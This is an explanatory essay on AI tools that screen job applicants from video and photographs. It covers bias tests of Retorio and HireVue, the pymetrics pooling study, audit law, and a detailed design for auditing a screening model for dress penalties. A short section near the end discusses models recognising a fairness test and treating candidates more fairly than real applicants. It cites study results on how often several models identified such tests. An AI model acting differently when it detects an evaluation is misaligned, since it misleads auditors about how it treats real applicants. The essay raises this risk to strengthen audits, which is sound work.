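Retorio, a spin-off of the Technical University of Munich, has described a product that assesses applicants on video. Its page *Video recruitment done right*, online in September 2025, offers a personality profile based on an interview of about five minutes and promises to cut the time to hire by up to 70%. One customer quoted there says the software detects "non-fitting candidates with high accuracy".

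By February 2026 the company was describing its business differently. Retorio's *Navigating AI Coaching Compliance* (2026) presents the software as training for sales staff and states that it is not for automated employment decisions. But Retorio's page *The AI Act* states both that companies use the platform only for training and that it helps them select employees and gives recruiters access to video applications. These documents do not make clear whether an employer can still buy Retorio's software to assess applicants.

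A product that records video does not necessarily analyse the images. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann answered questions from the interview software MyInterview by reading a Wikipedia article aloud in German. It rated her a 73% match for an office job, although she was supposed to be speaking English. A psychologist working with the company said the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice. Software sold for reading CVs may pass the photograph to a model even if the vendor never mentions photographs, because some systems turn each PDF page into an image.

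### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In February 2021 the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), published a test of Retorio's software, which scored people on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). BR's journalists had a white actress appear with different outfits, hair and accessories. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, wearing glasses lowered her conscientiousness score, and wearing a headscarf greatly lowered her neuroticism score.

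The journalists also changed things that had nothing to do with the person. The software rated an Asian man much more conscientious and less neurotic with art or a bookshelf behind him than in front of a plain background. When they darkened a video of a Black woman, it rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. Changing the sound made little difference, although the software was supposed to take sound into account.

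The darkened video is the best controlled of these comparisons because the journalists altered an existing recording. The actress had to perform again in each outfit, so small differences in her expression could explain part of the change in her scores. Inverse reports the direction of the changes but no figures, so their sizes cannot be compared with those in the human experiments.

The directions of the effects do not clearly match the human pattern either. The lower neuroticism score with the headscarf would usually count in an applicant's favour, yet German employers in Weichselbaumer's experiment were much less likely to respond to the woman in a headscarf. However, a personality score is not a hiring recommendation, and the headscarf test used only one actress. The bookshelf result fits better with later findings, since most of the models Kim and colleagues tested preferred a man in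 an office to the same man at home.

Retorio replied that the software takes these factors into account as people do in a normal job interview. This reply concedes the main point and weakens the company's claim to remove bias from recruitment. Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger told MIT Technology Review that he did not know the details of BR's methods, and that the software was "not an automatic filter" because people also assess the applicants. But a recruiter who watches the video also sees the headscarf and the bookshelf, and may make the same mistake as the software.

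Retorio now states that its software ignores the background of an application video and the applicant's hair colour. It may have changed the software since 2021, but the page with this statement gives no test results for backgrounds. Retorio also promises to count only factors within the applicant's control. Clothes, glasses and headscarves are such factors, so the promise does not rule out a dress penalty.

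### How human impressions entered the software

Retorio trained its model to predict human ratings of personality, according to an undated white paper from the company. More than 2,500 people rated others in short video clips, and the dataset covered over 12,000 people. If the raters thought a man in a cheap shirt was less conscientious, the model could learn to score him lower too. Oh and colleagues found that kind of effect in human ratings of competence and, more weakly, of other traits.

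Retorio checked the ratings for differences between groups, such as Black and white people, and adjusted the averages where it found any. This method would not remove a penalty for cheap clothes within each group. It would also miss a penalty that was larger for women than for men if the overall averages for women and men were equal.

The company then ran the model on FairFace, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs of people from seven ethnic groups. The average scores were nearly the same across groups. Openness, for example, ranged from 0.53 to 0.56. This is reasonable evidence against large average differences by race, age or sex. But the white paper does not report a test in which the same person wore different clothes.

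Retorio claims 90% accuracy, meaning that its model's predictions differ from the human raters' average by about 10%, such as 2.7 or 3.3 instead of 3. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that gave everyone a 3 would do as well if the human ratings followed a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of just under 0.4.

A better measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Retorio reports 0.53 to 0.62 between its model and the raters, and argues that a moderate figure is ideal because perfect agreement would mean the model had copied the raters' stereotypes. But the figure does not show which parts of the raters' judgments the model failed to copy, so the model could have kept the stereotypes and lost something more useful.

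### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

HireVue records applicants answering interview questions and scores their answers. The privacy group EPIC (2021) complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission about a year before the change became public. EPIC objected to the company's claims that its tools could measure qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", and called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

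On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it would no longer rely on facial analysis. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company had already dropped the feature in March 2020. The company said that software had become better at analysing language, and that its internal research showed visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". According to EPIC, it also acknowledged the public outcry.

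HireVue's main stated reason for removing facial analysis was therefore that it no longer improved predictions, not that it was unfair. A company facing a complaint has an interest in giving a technical reason, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that employers using other vendors' products would also lose little by leaving the picture out. HireVue also released an outside audit, which found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, according to RecruitingDaily's *HCM Talent Technology Roundup Jan 22, 2021* (2021). Since the company had already removed facial analysis by then, the audit probably shows little about the earlier version.

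The decision affected many applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms by May 2023. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that, after HireVue removed facial analysis, the software still used applicants' intonation and behaviour as well as their words.

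### The case for reading personality from a photograph

The "Photo Big Five" of Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue are the same five traits that Retorio scores, but inferred from a single photograph. Their study of 96,000 MBA graduates found that LinkedIn pictures helped predict the graduates' pay.

*AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, an early description of the work, suggested that firms could adopt the measure widely for hiring and promotion. The abstract of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* from early 2025 also called the measure suitable for hiring, because photographs are easier to obtain than personality questionnaires and may be harder to manipulate, but it warned about statistical discrimination and individual autonomy. The 2026 abstract keeps the warning but no longer calls the measure suitable for hiring.

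The claim about manipulation is doubtful. BR changed an applicant's personality scores with glasses and a bookshelf, and the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, a demonstration tool, lets visitors change their scores with lighting, glasses or filters. Neither used the model behind the Photo Big Five, and that model may be harder to manipulate. But applicants who knew that employers scored photographs would have a reason to edit theirs, and the MBA graduates had no such reason.

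Critics also object to the idea of inferring personality from faces. The algorithm comes from a 2020 paper in *Scientific Reports* that, according to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, is on a list of about two dozen papers described as "ML-laundered", which implies that machine learning has made a dubious idea look respectable. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Guenzel and Kogan offer some reasons why a face might reflect personality. Genes and hormones can influence both, and how others perceive someone can reinforce certain traits.

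The last of these reasons is a poor argument for using the measure in hiring. If people treat a man as a leader because of his face, and this makes him more confident, his photograph will predict his confidence. An employer who then selects him for his face adds to the advantage that made him more confident.

The 2026 abstract reports that graduates tend to enter occupations that value their traits, and that they earn more when their traits suit the job. Employers' shared beliefs about what, say, a salesperson looks like could produce this pattern. An employer could still take it as a reason to use photographs to match people to jobs instead of ranking them.

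A result from 96,000 people can also be too weak for decisions about individuals. With that many people, even a correlation of 0.01 between a trait and pay would be about three standard errors from zero. If the correlation were 0.1 and both measures followed bell curves, an employer who guessed that the graduate with the higher trait score earned more than another graduate would be right only about 53% of the time.

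### What New York's audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the impact ratio, the figure that the four-fifths rule compares with 80%.

The impact ratio does not account for clothes. Suppose a screening model shortlists 60% of applicants in expensive-looking clothes and 30% of equally qualified applicants in cheap ones. If half the women and half the men wear cheap clothes, the model shortlists 45% of each group. The impact ratio between women and men is then 100%, even though wearing cheap clothes halves an applicant's chance of being shortlisted.

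An audit can also miss a penalty that falls only on women. Suppose 5% of female applicants wear a headscarf, and wearing one reduces a woman's chance of selection from 50% to 15%, about the same proportional drop as in Weichselbaumer's experiment. The selection rate for all women is then 48.25%. If the rate for men is 50%, the impact ratio is 96.5%, far above the threshold.

The law has also had limited effect in practice. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers' discretion over whether they fall under it weakens compliance. They also point out a weakness in the city's guidance, which allows a vendor to supply data from several employers and appears, in its worked example, to merge all the data into a single calculation.

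### How pooled figures hid disparities

Bommasani and colleagues showed how much such merging can hide. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. The models received no photographs, names or information about clothes.

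The table shows the rate at which pymetrics recommended each group across all positions, the resulting impact ratio, and the share of individual positions with adverse impact against that group.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 97% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 91% | 5.3% |
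| Black | 52.5% | 90% | 10.6% |

Every group passed the four-fifths rule when the calculation pooled all positions. But about one position in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

For the last column, an impact ratio below 80% was not enough. The gap also had to be statistically significant, which Bommasani and colleagues tested with

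*z* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)],

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two groups' selection rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. They then corrected for testing hundreds of positions, since some would fail by luck. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%.

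Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the effect of pooling results across jobs with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70% of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of the white applicants for each. Across both kinds of job, the tool recommends 50% of each group. In finance alone, however, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 60% and *z* is about −2.9.

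In the pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than this kind of cancelling out. Very few positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so they could offset little of the disadvantage to Black applicants in other positions. Instead, the many positions with small gaps brought the pooled ratio above the threshold. The same could happen with models that see photographs. InternVL2-8B scored men about 7 points higher than women for construction jobs in PopResume, but construction accounts for only about 10% of the résumés. If every occupation had the same mix of women and men, that gap would add 0.7 points to the pooled figure.

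In the pymetrics study, equal recommendation rates in the affected positions would have advanced about 41,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes these as applications from qualified candidates, but the researchers had no independent measure of qualifications, so the study does not establish that the rejected applicants deserved to advance. About 60% of applicants also gave no information about their race. US law treats adverse impact as grounds for an investigation, and a 2025 executive order has made the future of even that standard uncertain.

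Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and an earlier outside review found that the company had done this during training for the seven models examined. The disparities still appeared among real applicants, so a vendor's test before release cannot replace checking for them in each job once people have applied.

### The same rejection from many employers

When many employers buy from one vendor, an applicant can receive the same judgement repeatedly. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

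Photographs could cause the same problem, since applicants often send one picture to every employer. Human recruiters differ in how they react to a headscarf or a cheap shirt, so an applicant whom one rejects may succeed with another. If those employers all used the same model with similar instructions, the applicant would face the same penalty at each of them.

### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, whether or not the applications contain photographs. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

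The amendment also extends the legal basis in EU data protection law for some processing of personal data to detect bias. This may help auditors, who must record information about religion or race to check whether a model penalises headscarves or darker skin.

The EU already bans emotion recognition in the workplace. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources in the EU* lists it among the prohibited practices, and Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Personalwesen* (2025) gives 2 February 2025 as the date by which companies had to stop them. Retorio argues that the ban does not cover its software, because the law exempts the detection of obvious expressions such as a smile. That reading is fair for software that only reports smiles, but less convincing for the personality model in the company's white paper, which scored neuroticism and described it as "a long-term emotional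 state". A model that scores how suitable an applicant looks, without inferring emotions, would fall under the high-risk rules instead.

PYMNTS reports that California's existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions, and that an employer cannot escape liability by blaming the software. The state's regulations on such systems took effect on 1 October 2025. In July 2026, legislators were still working on bills that would also require testing the systems and disclosing their use.

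Some dress penalties are easier to challenge under discrimination law than others. A model that marks women down for wearing headscarves could expose an employer to a religious discrimination claim. Wearing cheap clothes is not a protected characteristic, so an applicant rejected for it would probably have to show that the penalty fell more heavily on a protected group.

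## How to build an audit that copies the human experiments

An auditor can measure a dress penalty by giving a screening model the same application several times and changing only the applicant's clothes. The auditor needs several hundred faces to find out whether the penalty differs by race and gender. To compare the model with people, the auditor also needs people to judge the same applications.

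### Borrowing from the human experiments

Most parts of such an audit have a counterpart in an experiment on people.

| Feature | Human experiments | Audit of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Outfits rated beforehand | Judges rated how rich or poor each man looked in two outfits | Raters judge every top on women and men, Black and white |
| Faces and clothes crossed at random | Eight faces appeared in ten outfits | Software assigns 142 pairs of tops at random to 568 faces |
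| Common outfit | Both newscasters wore the same cycling uniform | Every face also appears in the same grey T-shirt |
| Instruction to ignore appearance | Experimenters asked participants to ignore the clothes | The prompt comes with and without an instruction to ignore the photograph |
| Matched résumés | German firms saw the same record with or without a headscarf | Each face keeps the same résumé in every outfit |
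| High-status and low-status jobs | Students judged a manager or a receptionist | Every applicant applies for both jobs |

The main comparison should be between richer-looking and poorer-looking casual tops, such as T-shirts, shirts and sweaters. The human evidence is strongest for these, and both women and men wear them, so the auditor doesn't need to find equivalent "sexy" outfits for each. The auditor should draw the tops at random from all those that raters clearly judge to look richer or poorer. Picking the most extreme ones, as the human experiments did, would exaggerate the penalty for ordinary clothes.

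The 568 faces are photographs of real people, 142 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. One person from each group wears each pair of tops, so no group gets better clothes than another.

The audit uses seven pictures of each person: the unaltered photograph, two control edits, the grey T-shirt, a richer-looking top, a poorer-looking top and a business suit. The grey T-shirt shows how the model responds to race and gender when everyone dresses alike, and whether a gap between the richer-looking and poorer-looking tops comes from a bonus for one or a penalty for the other.

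Each person's résumé has an applicant number instead of a name and comes in four versions, with two, four, six or eight years of experience. If the job advertisement asks for four years, the two-year version is underqualified. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) includes unqualified candidates because a model can wrongly promote a weak applicant as well as wrongly reject a strong one.

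With two jobs, this makes 568 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 31,808 applications. Text-only audits have been about as large. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes one with 30,384 evaluations, and Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models.

The auditor can use the same faces in smaller tests of other penalties that people impose. They could compare sexualised with professional dress on women applying to be managers or receptionists, add a headscarf to some of the women's pictures, and compare natural with straightened hair on Black women applying for consulting and advertising jobs.

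### Could the editing software cause the effect?

Running a picture through an image editor can change a model's answer even when the editor is told to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3.5-9B on 500 pictures. When the editor was told to preserve the picture, the model's answer changed in 3.6% or 8.0% of cases, depending on the prompt. Removing an object changed the answer in 9.4% or 13.8%. An auditor who compared unaltered photographs with edited ones could therefore mistake a good deal of editing noise for an effect of clothes.

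The two control edits measure this noise. In one, the editor processes the photograph without changing what it shows. In the other, it replaces the person's top with a near-copy, so it alters the same part of the picture as the real edits do. If either control shifts the scores as much as the poorer-looking top does, the auditor cannot attribute that top's effect to dress.

The audit measures the dress effect by comparing two edited pictures, so any artefact they share cancels out. The editing software can still bias the comparison if it treats the two tops differently, for instance by smoothing the skin above one of them. The auditor can prevent this by pasting the original face back into every version.

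People should also check the finished pictures, judging separately whether each picture looks edited and whether the top looks as rich or poor as intended. Both checks are needed because an edit can be hard to spot and still fail to make the intended change. In a study of medical scans, *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) used software to erase signs of disease from images. Two trainee physicians could barely tell the edited images from unedited ones, but they still reported the disease in 54.7% of their readings of the erased images.

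Sceptics may still distrust edited pictures, so the auditor could also photograph 50 volunteers in real tops and run the same comparison on the unedited photographs. With so few people, this check would reliably detect only a penalty of about 2.4 points or more, assuming faces vary as much as in the sample-size calculation below.

### Keeping the applicant's performance the same

To answer the objection that employers may fairly judge dress, the auditor can also ask for a score on something that clothes cannot affect.

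A 2025 experiment used this method to test how GPT-4o rates lecture excerpts. The researcher made pictures of four teachers (a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man and a white man) in the same classroom, and placed each excerpt of 35 to 50 words over all four. There were 1,000 excerpts for each of four settings, from third-grade English to graduate mathematics, which made 16,000 pictures in total. GPT-4o rated each excerpt from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity and coherence. The prompt asked about the text and did not mention the teacher.

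The ratings still differed by race or gender in 18 of 32 comparisons. They usually favoured white teachers, and they favoured women in third-grade classes and men in graduate mathematics. The differences were small, at most about 0.1 points, but none was justified, because the words were the same. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sound by pairing identical recordings of speech with different faces.

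In the hiring audit, each application can include a short written answer to an interview question. The model scores the applicant's suitability and, in a separate request, only the quality of the answer. If a cheaper-looking top lowers the answer's score, the employer cannot defend the drop as a judgement about professional dress.

### Scores, refusals and shortlists

The model scores each application from 0 to 100 in a separate request, so no request contains two versions of the same person. A language model keeps no memory between sessions, as *Prestige over merit* (2025) points out, so earlier requests cannot reveal the experiment.

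The prompt should also let the model abstain, and the auditor should report how often it does so for each outfit and group. Unlike the models that Khazaie and colleagues tested, this one is given a résumé as well as a photograph, so it should rarely need to abstain. If it abstained on the applicants in poorer-looking tops whom it would have scored lowest, the average score for those tops would rise and hide part of the penalty. In practice, an applicant without a score may not make the shortlist.

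Refusals can also make the instruction to ignore the photograph look more effective than it is. Gurram tested 270 rules for turning a model's output on medical images into a decision. Every apparent improvement came from rules that changed how readily the system answered "absent" or referred the case to a doctor, not from telling diseased images from erased ones more accurately. An auditor should check whether the instruction shrinks the penalty among applications that the model scores both with and without the instruction.

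To test the shortlist, the auditor can follow *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which swaps each altered CV for the original in a pool of candidates and keeps everyone else's score fixed. With 100 applicants and ten places, the auditor records whether the person makes the top ten in each outfit. Scores and ranks can lead to different conclusions. In an example by Yashwant and colleagues, changes in score and shortlist membership stayed within tolerance, but two measures of ranking produced borderline warnings, one of them for the neutral baseline. A placebo comparison between two tops that raters consider equally rich would show how often the audit raises such false alarms.

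Some employers put several applications into one prompt, so a smaller part of the audit should too. Each prompt contains four applicants with different experience, and the model is allowed to rank them equally. The auditor then submits every list again in reverse order. In a similar test with names by Vohra and Ravikiran, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, that effect was about twice their largest estimate for race or gender, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

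### Prompts and model versions

The auditor should run three wordings of the prompt on the same applications. *Visual Persuasion*, for example, describes the model as a recruiting agent, a leading recruiter or a headhunter. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording their prompt made almost no difference when they compared the same applications. Their earlier comparison had seemed to show that rewording produced a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that part of the study had ended up on weaker applications.

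The prompt should also resemble one an employer would use. According to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), anti-bias instructions reduced bias to nearly zero in simple tests. When the prompts included realistic company details, the gap in interview rates reached 15% for some combinations of model, company and instruction. An instruction to ignore the photograph could fail in the same way, so the auditor should test it with a real job advertisement and company description.

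Running all 31,808 applications with three wordings, each with and without the instruction, takes 190,848 requests per model. An auditor with less money could test the extra wordings and the instruction on a random quarter of the faces.

The audit report should give the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the image size and the settings, including whether step-by-step reasoning was on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, a small advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, though this test was exploratory. Results may not hold after an update, so an employer should repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model.

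### Asking people to judge the same applications

Most participants in the clothing experiments saw no résumé, so their ratings are not a direct benchmark for a screening model. The auditor should therefore recruit people, ideally recruiters, to score the same applications as the model in response to the same question. No participant should see the same candidate in two outfits. If 710 people each judge 32 applications, they provide 22,720 scores, or 20 for each of the 1,136 pictures with a richer-looking or poorer-looking top. The auditor should randomly assign each participant a job to recruit for and randomly decide who is told to ignore the photograph, which gives each picture five scores for each combination of job and instruction.

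Splitting the work this way also limits fatigue. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* notes that researchers may need more than 100 stimuli to detect smaller effects, but showing them all to every participant can make the answers less valid.

Another group of people should see only the pictures, for about a second each, as in the original experiments. If even they do not penalize the poorer-looking tops, the tops probably don't match the original clothes well enough, and a model that ignores them has not passed a meaningful test.

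### The regression

Let *Y<sub>ij</sub>* be the score for application *j* from person *i*, using only the richer-looking and poorer-looking tops. *P* is 1 for the poorer-looking top, *B* is 1 for a Black applicant, *W* is 1 for a woman, and each is otherwise 0. *E* is years of experience. The regression is

*Y<sub>ij</sub>* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*P<sub>ij</sub>* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*B<sub>i</sub>* + *b*<sub>3</sub>*W<sub>i</sub>* + *b*<sub>4</sub>*P<sub>ij</sub>B<sub>i</sub>* + *b*<sub>5</sub>*P<sub>ij</sub>W<sub>i</sub>* + *b*<sub>6</sub>*B<sub>i</sub>W<sub>i</sub>* + *b*<sub>7</sub>*P<sub>ij</sub>B<sub>i</sub>W<sub>i</sub>* + *cE<sub>ij</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*,

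where *e* is the part of the score that the other terms do not explain.

The dress effect for white men is *b*<sub>1</sub>. For Black men it is *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>4</sub>, and for white women *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>5</sub>. For Black women it is *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>4</sub> + *b*<sub>5</sub> + *b*<sub>7</sub>, so *b*<sub>7</sub> measures how far the effect for Black women differs from the one predicted from the other three groups. Fitting the regression separately for managers and receptionists shows whether the status of the job changes these effects.

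Two separate penalties can look like an interaction. Suppose the model scores everyone 2 points lower in a poorer-looking top, and scores Black women 1 point lower whatever they wear. A Black woman in a poorer-looking top then scores 3 points below a white man in a richer-looking one. That gap is larger than either penalty alone, but *b*<sub>4</sub>, *b*<sub>5</sub> and *b*<sub>7</sub> are all zero, because the top lowers her score by the same amount as his.

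Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show how often this mistake could occur. They built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and tested 738 subgroups in each. A common rule flags any subgroup that fares worse than either of its characteristics would predict alone. This rule raised an average of 66.1 false alarms per dataset. Comparing each subgroup with the sum of the separate effects, and using a suitable significance test, cut the average to 0.09. They also found that rounding answers to a short scale can create interactions, which is a reason to ask for scores out of 100 instead of out of five.

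The standard errors must be clustered by face to allow for the correlation among each person's scores. The reason is easier to see if the auditor calculates a dress effect for each person, which is the average score in the poorer-looking top minus the average in the richer-looking one. This gives 568 numbers for the 568 people, however many requests the auditor sent. Estimates that combine the four groups should also account for four people sharing each pair of tops.

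The auditor should publish these individual effects in a chart like those described in *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025), because an average can hide large differences between people. Simonsohn and two colleagues also argue that researchers should choose stimuli mainly to ensure that the experiment tests the intended cause. For example, if all the poorer-looking tops were darker than the richer-looking ones, adding a hundred more that followed the same pattern would not separate the effect of apparent wealth from that of colour.

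### Measuring an outfit in years of experience

Years of experience can provide a common unit for people and models, because both judge the same résumés:

years needed to offset the outfit = −(dress effect) / (effect of one more year of experience).

Suppose a poorer-looking top lowers a model's score by 2 points, and each year of experience raises it by 0.8. The applicant needs 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 more years of experience to make up for the top. If the same top lowers people's ratings by 0.3 on a nine-point scale, and each year of experience raises them by 0.15, the applicant needs 2 more years to make up for it. The model's penalty is then larger by half a year of experience.

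This unit also works for a model whose scores barely vary, because the ratio still shows how the model weighs dress against experience.

The ratio is meaningless if experience hardly affects the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some résumé-scoring models looked unbiased only because they could not distinguish good candidates from bad ones. The auditor should first check that more experience clearly raises the score, and use the ratio only within the tested range of two to eight years. The value of a year may also differ between groups. If a model gives women less credit for experience than it gives men, a woman will need more years to offset the same penalty in points.

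### How many faces?

The number of faces depends on how much the dress effect varies from one person to the next. If its standard deviation across faces is σ, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of δ at the usual 5% level is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

With a standard deviation of 6 points and an effect of 2 points, the auditor needs 7.84 × 36 / 4 = 70.6, or 71 faces. Detecting a 2-point difference between two groups' dress effects takes twice as many faces in each group, or 142, which makes 568 across four groups. The standard deviation of 6 points is an assumption that the auditor should check with a small pilot. If it were actually 12, the audit would need four times as many faces.

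The audit can detect smaller differences when it combines groups. With 284 women and 284 men, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gender difference of 1.4 points in the dress penalty. But it can reliably detect *b*<sub>7</sub>, the extra penalty specific to Black women, only if it is 2.8 points or more. Detecting an extra penalty of 2 points would take 283 faces per group, or 1,132 in total.

Showing each person in both tops greatly reduces the number of people required. If different people wore the two tops, and scores varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting the same 2-point average effect would take 784 people instead of 71.

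### Repeated answers are no substitute for more faces

A model may give slightly different scores to the same application on repeated runs, so averaging several runs makes each person's score more precise. Averaging does not show how the model would score other people.

A standard deviation of 6 points is a variance of 36 (6 squared). Suppose 25 of that comes from real differences between faces and 11 from random variation between answers. The table shows the standard error of the average dress effect.

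| Design | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 71 faces, one answer per picture | 0.71 |
| 71 faces, ten answers per picture | 0.61 |
| 71 faces, unlimited answers | 0.59 |
| 142 faces, one answer per picture | 0.50 |

Doubling the number of faces therefore helps more than any number of repeated answers.

The error is worse if the auditor treats the repeated answers as independent. Ten dress effects from each of 71 faces would look like 710 observations, with a standard error of 0.23 instead of 0.61. *GYROval* (2026) gives the correction, called the design effect:

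design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of answers per face and ρ is the correlation between them. Here ρ is 25/36, so the design effect is 7.25, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √7.25 ≈ 2.7. This is realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions per passage.

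Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier results. Lowering it can change the model's behaviour and may turn random variation between answers into fixed differences between test items, so an auditor should use the employer's setting.

The lecture experiment had the same weakness. It used 4,000 excerpts but only one picture of each kind of teacher. GPT-4o may have rated text shown with the white woman higher because of her race or because of something else about that picture, and more excerpts could not settle which. A replication would need new faces. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes the same point about psychology experiments in general.

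### What a penalty does to a shortlist

If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff admits 10% of applicants who have no penalty, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above their average. A penalty of 0.33 standard deviations, about the size of the penalty for the woman newscaster in sexualised dress, lowers the average of the penalised applicants by that amount. The same cutoff is then 1.61 standard deviations above their average, and only about 5.4% of them get through.

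The ratio is 54%, far below the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. US law applies the rule to groups such as women and men, not to outfits, but it still helps show how serious a penalty is. If this penalty fell on every member of a protected group and nobody else, the group's selection rate would fail the rule.

Even a much smaller penalty can matter at this cutoff, because the ratio drops below 80% once the penalty exceeds about 0.12 standard deviations, or 1.2 points if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If an employer shortlists half of its applicants, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.5 points for the ratio to fall below 80%.

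### Showing that a model has no penalty

To support a claim of "no effect", the auditor needs an equivalence test, not just a non-significant result. The test checks whether the data rule out any penalty large enough to matter.

Before collecting data, the auditor chooses the largest acceptable effect. For an employer that shortlists 10% of applicants, the calculation above suggests 1.2 points. The model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the dress effect lies entirely between −1.2 and +1.2. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 passes, but one from −3 to 1 does not, even though it includes zero.

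If the true effect is zero and its standard deviation across faces is 6 points, the auditor needs about 215 faces for an 80% chance of passing. The 568 faces should therefore be enough to clear a model of an average dress penalty. They are probably too few to show that the penalty differs by less than 1.2 points between women and men. The smallest achievable margin for that comparison is about 1.5 points.

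Vohra and Ravikiran's study shows that failing to find a penalty doesn't rule one out. Their first estimate of the racial gap in hiring ranks was close to zero, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.20 places. The gap of 0.067 places reported in an earlier study of charitable aid falls well within that range. After ranking 12,000 more candidates, they could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage.

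They also planted racial gaps of known size in their data to see whether the analysis would find them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An auditor of photographs can do the same by subtracting a known number of points from some scores. If the analysis misses a planted 2-point penalty, a finding of no dress effect is only weak evidence that there is none.

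### Would the model recognise the test?

A model that detects a fairness test might treat candidates more fairly than it treats real applicants. This risk is serious when the model sees several copies of one résumé side by side, but much smaller when it scores one application at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models one application at a time and asked an open-ended question about what the request was for, no model described it as a fairness or bias test.

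When models chose a prompt's purpose from a list, the share of single applications they called fairness tests ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they also gave that answer for 74% of the placebo prompts, which contained no racial or gender comparison, so the option itself seems to have prompted the answer. An auditor should ask an open question about the purpose instead, in a separate session after collecting the scores.

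These results come from applications without photographs, and a portrait might make a model more likely to identify an application as a test. A model may also identify a test without mentioning it in its output. To look for signs of this, the auditor can make some prompts more realistic, for example by adding the company's name and usual instructions, and check whether the dress penalty changes.

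An employer can also use real applications, with the applicants' consent. After the hiring decision, it can change only the clothes in the photograph and run the application through the same system again. Everything else the model receives is the same as in normal use.
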